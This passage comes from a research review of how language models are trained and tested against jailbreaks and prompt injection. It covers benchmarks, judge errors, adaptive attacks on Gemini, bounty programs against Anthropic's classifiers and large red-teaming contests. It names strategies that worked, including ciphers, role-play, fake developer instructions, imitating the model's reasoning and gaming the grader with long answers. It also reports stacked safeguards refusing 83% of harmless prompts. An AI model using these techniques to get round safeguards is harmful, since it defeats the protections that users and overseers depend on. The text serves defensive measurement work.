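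The likelihood filter's results varied even more. It blocked every prompt that carried an optimised suffix and none of the prompts from the genetic search, so a tester who held out only suffix attacks would call it a complete defence. A tester who relies on one held-out family can therefore choose the wrong defence, and could just as easily choose the wrong training set. If a set of 100 attack types happened to include something like the rewriting attack and a set of 10 did not, a tester who used only rewriting would attribute the effect of that one type to variety.

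### How benchmarks seek coverage

Benchmark designers collect many kinds of attacks to avoid depending on one. Two recent projects automate this collection, but both measure coverage mainly by harmful requests and topics, which doesn't ensure a range of attack types.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, start with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. They run published attack methods against four small open models and pool the resulting prompts. They then use a rule to select a fixed number of prompts, guided by how many of the four models each one jailbroke. Everyone tests on the same final set, so scores are comparable. The team can rerun the process whenever new attacks appear, so they can build a test from methods published after a model's training ended.

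Choosing a selection rule involves a trade-off. The table shows results for single-message attacks on ten models that were not used to build the benchmark. The last column is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

| Selection rule | Average success rate | Requests covered | Model pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.1% | 95% | 86.7% |
| Most successful prompts overall | 81.8% | 77.5% | 71.1% |
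| Best prompt for each request in turn | 73.3% | 100% | 84.4% |
| One best prompt per request, then the most successful overall | 80.3% | 100% | 75.6% |

Choosing the strongest prompts drops 45 of the 200 requests. It also makes models harder to tell apart, since prompts that work on almost every model give them all similar scores. Taking the best prompt for each request in turn lowers the success rate by 8.5 points but keeps every request.

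None of these rules sets a quota for attack types, so if one method works especially well on the four development models, its prompts can fill much of the benchmark. A tester who wants variety could apply the same idea to attack types and take the best prompt of each type in turn. Several of the training experiments above also used one of the development models, Llama 3.1 8B. A benchmark selected this way would favour attacks that work on that model, so comparisons with models from other families could be unfair.

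Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *MultiBreak*, a benchmark of conversations with two to six user messages. They gathered harmful requests from earlier datasets, removed near-duplicates, and trained three language models to write an attack conversation for each request. They then tried every conversation on several target models and had several judges score the answers. They added conversations that usually succeeded to the benchmark and used them to train the three models for the next round. If the results varied widely between targets and judges, another model rewrote the conversation for a second try. They discarded the rest, along with any that had drifted too far from the original request. Once an attack succeeded for a request, they removed that request from the pool so that later rounds concentrated on those that remained.

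The resulting dataset contains 10,389 conversations on 2,665 distinct requests in 26 topic categories. RedQueen, an earlier benchmark, has 56,000 conversations, made by putting 1,400 requests through 40 templates, but Song and colleagues count only 656 distinct requests among them.

MultiBreak groups its attacks by subject, such as phishing and financial advice, so neither its categories nor its size shows how many attack types it contains. The same three generators wrote most of the conversations and may have relied on a few tactics. The benchmark also keeps only successful attacks, which leaves out types the target models already resisted. High success rates are therefore partly a result of this selection, and a developer can't use the benchmark to check whether new training has weakened a model against attacks it used to refuse.

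### Averages and worst cases

Suppose three attack types succeed against a model 2%, 2% and 50% of the time. The average success rate is 18%, but the highest rate, 50%, is the one that matters against an attacker who knows which type works.

A pooled average also depends on how many prompts of each type the tester has. With 1,000 prompts for each of the two weak attack types and 100 for the strong one, 90 of 2,100 attacks would succeed, a pooled rate of 4.3%. Giving each type's success rate equal weight avoids this problem, but the two low rates still pull the average down and obscure how often the strong attack succeeds. The clearest report gives the success rate for every type, along with the mean and the highest rate.

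If a tester knows of two attack types that succeed about 2% of the time but has never thought of a third that succeeds half the time, testing more prompts of the first two won't reveal the model's weakness to the third. With 100 prompts of each known type, the estimated success rate is 2%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. With 5,000 of each, the margin falls to about 0.3 points.

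The same point applies to averages over many types. If a tester draws T attack types at random and tries n prompts of each, the variance of the average success rate is approximately

B/T + W/(T·n),

where B is the variance in true success rates between types and W is the average variance of individual outcomes within a type. More prompts of each type shrink only the second term. With the three rates above and 100 prompts of each type, the first term corresponds to a standard error of 16 percentage points and the second to less than 2.

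Dividing the same 300 prompts among 30 attack types, with 10 prompts each, would cut the total standard error from about 16 points to about 5, if the rates varied as much. Whether or not the same is true of training sets, a test set usually gains much more from a new attack type than from more examples of an old one. But no one can sample at random from all possible attacks, so even a small standard error applies only to attacks similar to those the tester collected.

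Ten prompts per type are enough to notice an attack that works half the time, which would fail on all ten only about one time in 1,000. An attack that works 20% of the time would fail on all ten about 11% of the time. The highest of 30 measured success rates is likely to be too high by chance, so a tester should retry the few types with the highest rates on new prompts before reporting a worst case.

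### Judges

Errors by the model that judges whether attacks succeeded can look like differences in resistance. Song and colleagues scored the same benchmark with two judges, Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini. With Llama Guard, the measured attack success rate against a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was 83.3%, the highest among the five target models. With GPT-4o-mini, it was 26.6%, the lowest of the five.

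No single judge was best for every model. On a sample of conversations, Llama Guard agreed with human labels 77.2% of the time for DeepSeek's answers, while the GPT judge agreed only 13.4% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini's answers, the GPT judge did better, with 91.3% agreement against Llama Guard's 79.2%. Checking a judge on one model's answers therefore doesn't establish its accuracy on another's. Training can also change how a model writes, so the check should include answers from before and after training.

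Judges can also be inconsistent. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their judge identical text twice, at a setting meant to remove randomness, its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases. They therefore had it judge each distinct answer five times and used the majority verdict wherever that answer appeared.

Their judge also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers. A second judge found that 167 of these were harmful, meaning the attack had succeeded. Counting a refusal to judge as a failed attack would have lowered the genetic search's success rate by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards. Counting refusals this way could make the attack types that produce the most alarming answers look the least effective.

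A fixed error rate matters most when attacks rarely succeed. If a judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a true success rate p appears as

s·p + f·(1 − p).

With s = 90% and f = 5%, a true rate of 50% appears as 47.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. A true rate of 2% appears as 6.7%, and almost three-quarters of the reported successes are false alarms. Measuring small differences between well-defended models therefore requires people to check the reported successes.

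### Thresholds and over-refusal

Developers usually set a filter's threshold by choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate on a collection of harmless prompts, but the rate may be different on other prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of several safeguards to block about 1% of a general collection of instructions. At that threshold, one safeguard, a linear probe on the middle layer of Vicuna, blocked 26% of harmless prompts on subjects similar to those of the harmful test requests.

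A measure that doesn't depend on a threshold can also mislead. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on undisguised prompts, meaning it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 93% of the time. It blocked 89% of undisguised harmful requests but none of the prompts from the genetic search, which had lowered their scores to well below the threshold. A tester comparing two training sets should hold the false-alarm rate equal for both, use harmless prompts that resemble the attacks, and measure how many disguised attacks get through.

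Running the same attack prompts on the undefended model shows how many of the blocked attacks would have succeeded without the defense. On Llama 2, which has stronger safety training than Vicuna, the probe blocked 64% of a shared set of attack prompts. But the model would have resisted almost all of the blocked prompts anyway, so the probe prevented very few harmful answers.

Layering safeguards can also raise over-refusal far more than separate tests suggest. Vicuna refused 8% of the 100 harmless prompts on its own and 26% with only the guard classifier. With all seven safeguards it refused 83%, including 23 prompts that it had not refused with any single safeguard. Adding the other six safeguards to the guard classifier lowered the genetic search's success rate only from 3% to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A developer who measured only the attack success rate would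 have missed almost all of the effect of those six safeguards.

### A protocol that separates variety from quantity

A better experiment would vary the number of attack types and the number of examples independently, then test every model on the same attack families held out of training. The table shows one possible grid, with the number of examples per type in each cell.

| Attack types in training | 200 examples in total | 1,000 in total | 5,000 in total |
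|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 250 |

Each column shows the effect of more attack types at a fixed total number of examples, and each row shows the effect of more examples of the same types.

All the sets in a column should use the same harmful requests, each disguised once, with the same safe answers and the same proportion of harmless prompts. Some of the harmless prompts should be written in each attack style used for training. The smaller sets should repeat their examples so that every model gets the same number of weight updates, as in the rapid-response experiments. The experimenter should also measure how well each attack type works on the original model. Types that almost never succeed would teach the model little and leave almost no room for improvement in a test. Without this measurement, differences in attack strength could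 also be mistaken for an effect of variety, as may have happened in TRIDENT.

The experimenter repeats the whole grid with different random draws of attack types, perhaps ten times. Repetition matters most in the first row, where each set has only one type. Each draw should hold out several whole families, such as three out of eight, and different draws should hold out different ones. Otherwise, one family with an obvious cue could decide the outcome. Too few repetitions can mislead, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found on Llama 2, where their first two runs supported a clear conclusion about which safeguards fail together and the third overturned it.

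The analysis has to allow for some requests being easier to obtain than others. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's genetic-search experiment on Vicuna, a statistical model attributed 69% of the variance in whether an attack succeeded to the request itself. If p is the probability that an attack succeeds, T the number of training types and N the total number of examples, a suitable model is

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + b·log₂T + c·log₂N + request effect + draw effect + test-family effect.

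The coefficient b is the change in the log-odds of attack success when the number of types doubles and the total number of examples stays the same, and c is the change when the total doubles and the number of types stays the same. If b were −0.4 and c were −0.2, doubling the number of types would protect a model as much as quadrupling the number of examples. Adding a term in log₂T·log₂N would test whether the relative effect of types and examples changes as the training set grows.

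The experimenter should choose the held-out attack families, the judges and the main comparison before training starts, then report the attack success rate for each held-out family, along with the mean and worst rates across families. All models should be compared at the same rate of over-refusal. Running the grid on both a base model and a chat model would show how much the results depend on earlier safety training.

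Drawing each of the nine training sets ten times requires 90 training runs. Egida's small models cost about $3 each to train, so the runs would cost around $270 for one model. Assembling enough distinct attack types and having people check the judges' decisions would take far more effort than the training.

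## Adaptive attackers and deployed systems

Held-out tests use fixed prompts, but a real attacker can change a prompt after it fails. Researchers, companies and government institutes have tested defences against people and programs that do this, sometimes on products in public use.

### Why a good held-out score can mislead

Suppose a filter blocks 98 of every 100 prompts from an attack family that it never trained on. A tester would report an attack success rate of 2%. But an attacker who gets one prompt through can look for what made it work, perhaps its spreadsheet format, and write every later prompt that way. The attacker's success rate could then rise to nearly 100%, even though neither the filter nor the attack family has changed.

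Training on more attack types may leave fewer gaps in a model's defenses, but an attacker needs to find only one. Testers therefore also measure how many queries, how many hours or how much money it takes to find a gap. A training set that raises the time needed from ten minutes to a week may be worth building even if a determined attacker still gets through.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that existing defences were less successful than their designers had claimed.

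### Prompt injection and Gemini

The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas in an indirect prompt injection a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the latest email, which contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to a stranger. The model has to detect that the instruction came from the email, because sending email is an ordinary task and recognising harmful subjects isn't enough to protect the user. Results on prompt injection may therefore not carry over to jailbreaks, but developers face the same choice between more attack types and more examples.

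*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 against these attacks. The team first wrote a varied set of conversations in which the model used tools such as email and had access to private information. They then generated attacks with three search algorithms: TAP and Actor Critic, which produce readable prose, and Beam Search, which looks for effective strings of random tokens. A fourth method used the results to generate many thousands more attacks. For each successful attack, the team produced a safe response in which the model ignored the planted instruction and did what the user had asked.

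The training and test sets used different tools, conversations and private information but the same attack algorithms, so the test measured whether resistance to familiar attack types carried over to new settings.

The team first tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks it had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools absent from the training data. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The team then reran the search algorithms directly against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often the best attack from each algorithm obtained a passport number in new conversations.

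| Search algorithm | Email tool (in training), Gemini 2.0 | Email tool, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar tool (not in training), Gemini 2.0 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had run only the fixed test. The 18% and 94.6% figures come from different mixtures of tools and private data, so adaptation alone doesn't explain the gap. Even so, TAP needed only 2,160 queries to find the attack that worked 94.6% of the time.

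TAP's attacks had helped seed Gemini 2.5's training data, so TAP was not a new attack type for the model. Even after training on thousands of examples, the model was still vulnerable to new attacks that TAP found. Developers may therefore be wrong to consider an attack type covered once the training set has many examples of it, at least when the attack is a search that can be run again on the new model.

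The average drop across the six comparisons was about 47 percentage points, but individual drops ranged from 5 to 99 points. Training worked better against random-looking strings, which share an obvious cue, than against prose. Resistance to TAP also carried over poorly from the email tool to the calendar. However, Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many ways besides this training, and the team suspects that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it easier to attack with prose.

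Adding a warning to the prompt against revealing private information reduced attack success more than the training did. With the warning, TAP's success rate with the calendar tool fell to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But the test covered only one kind of harm, and the warning was written for it. The warning could also stop a user from deliberately sharing private information, and Shi and colleagues think it may fail against more complex attacks.

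They also tested eight defences for Gemini 2.0, including this warning, against both fixed and adaptive attacks. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and algorithm. It did worse in the other eight, probably because the defence gave the search algorithm poor feedback. A failed adaptive attack may therefore mean only that the search didn't find an attack that works, so a careful tester also runs fixed attacks.

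### Thousands of hours against Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has invited outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on synthetic examples transformed in many ways. A universal jailbreak is a single method that obtains detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field.

In a private program, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this early filter also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

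Participants tried many attack types, including gradual escalation over several turns, role-play, encodings, text hidden in images and splitting a task into harmless-looking parts. The most successful reports varied much less and mostly used two strategies. One was to reword the question until it seemed innocent, and the other was to elicit very long answers, which gained points from the automatic grader because of their length. None of the successes used well-known universal jailbreaks that keep the harmful intent explicit. Apparently, the filters had blocked many attack types and a few weaknesses remained, some of them in the grading.

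Anthropic then opened a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over about 3,700 hours, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with the system. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic judged to be borderline universal.

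The most successful approaches used ciphers, role-play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection, all of which were familiar techniques by 2025. Anthropic doesn't report how closely the winning prompts resembled the filter's training data, so the prompts may have been new combinations of known techniques or just better examples of them.

The demonstration made the attackers' work easier in some ways. They could see from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, which someone seeking a real weapon could not easily find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged for the whole week, although in normal use it could have repaired them. But the programmer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions is still a worrying gap. In the private program, nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions that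 met the half-detail standard.

Cunningham and colleagues later ran similar programs against four versions of the system. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it led the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | Four universal jailbreaks, 27 hours on average |
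| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | One universal jailbreak, 100 hours |
| Small filter first, larger filter if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours on average |
| Final version, with a probe of the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 30 hours |

Nobody in these programs found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two versions, and participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final one. But experts working outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and considerable effort, so the result of a public program depends on who takes part.

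The final version also has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between programs.

Some attacks that get past the filters also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to hard science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A filter that forces attackers to disguise their prompts in ways that degrade the answers can therefore reduce harm even when it fails to block the attack. An attack success rate based only on whether prompts were blocked would not reflect that benefit.

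### How attacks cluster in large competitions

Two competitions run by the security company Gray Swan produced enough attacks to show what types they fall into. Both tested agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), and prompt injection made up much or all of the attacks.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Most successful attacks were closely tailored to one task and one model, but a substantial minority worked in many settings with only small changes. One template, in which only the harmful request had to be replaced, worked on 45% to 58% of the tasks for three Gemini models.

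Common strategies included fake new instructions from the developer, imitations of the model's own reasoning, and claims that a new session had begun. Versions of the fake developer instructions worked on every model and every task.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. A language model described the strategies in each submission, producing more than 150,000 descriptions. A program grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, which another model and the researchers reduced to 27 strategies. One could therefore count the same attacks as nearly 1,000 types or as 27.

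Imitating the model's reasoning was again among the strategies, and this time it had the highest success rate, but only 4.3% compared with 3.2% for all attempts. The strategy is therefore a weak predictor of whether an attack will work, probably because examples of one strategy differ so much in quality and most attempts combine several strategies. This suggests that one or two examples of each of the 27 strategies would make a poor training set.

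The best attack strategies also differed between agents that call tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a screen. Only one strategy ranked in the top three in more than one setting. A training set drawn from one setting could therefore leave out many of the strategies that work in another.

Dziemian and colleagues also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. These attacks worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five groups each came from a single participant. A developer whose testers did not include those four people might never have seen those attacks, however many examples the other testers wrote.

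Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest, so participants were not running out of prompts that worked. They may not have been finding new types, however, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and someone who reused one template with small changes would produce the same steady rise. A running count of distinct strategies among the successes would better help a developer decide when to stop collecting new types.

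The contest also shows that it matters which model an attack was found on. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who collects attacks by testing a weak model may end up with thousands of examples, perhaps of many types, that are no use for training a strong model.

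Attackers chose where to spend their time and could reuse an attack that worked on one model against the next, so the results may overstate how well attacks transfer. They also saw the whole conversation before writing each injection, which few real attackers could do. The success rates therefore reflect the contest more accurately than daily use.

### Effort measured by institutes and companies

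The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. But it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. He attributes such gains to work on safeguards, since a model's general ability is only weakly related to its resistance.

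The effort needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the subject of the request. Davies reports 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, probably because developers have put their strongest defences around biological weapons. A single figure for a model's resistance can therefore miss a large difference between subjects.

More recent tests still find gaps. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that the red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In February 2026, UK AISI also announced a new automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Earlier training data could not have included examples of that attack, though it may have included similar prompts.

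A new model can resist some types of attack better than its predecessor and others worse. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6. But it was slightly more vulnerable to harmful system prompts and to prefill, where the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply.

These tests can also include many attempts but few types of attack. AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* describes hundreds of thousands of attempts on 7,826 harmful requests, all from four families of automated attack.

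### Why field results can't settle the choice

None of these results shows whether a deployed model's resistance comes from the variety of its training attacks or from their number. Companies rarely publish the training data, partly for security reasons. Sharma and colleagues deliberately leave out some details of their method, and Shi and colleagues don't report how many training attacks came from each algorithm or give results for training sets of different sizes.

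Deployed systems also combine several defences. Sharma and colleagues separated the effects of some of them by replaying a sample of prompts from their private program. The attack success rate was about 16% against a model without safety training and 14% with it. Adding the prompt filter reduced the rate to 2%, and then adding the answer filter reduced it to 0.5%. The attackers had written these prompts to get past the filters, often by softening the request, which is why so few worked even on the unprotected model. The filters provided most of the protection in this comparison, but it doesn't show which part of the filters' training data mattered.

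To measure how the variety or the number of training attacks affects a filter, a company would have to build two versions that differed only in that respect and let equally skilled attackers work on both. Suppose one version had 0.0187 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured on their oldest system, and the other had half as many. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 2.5 million attempts against each version, more than three times as many as the oldest system received.
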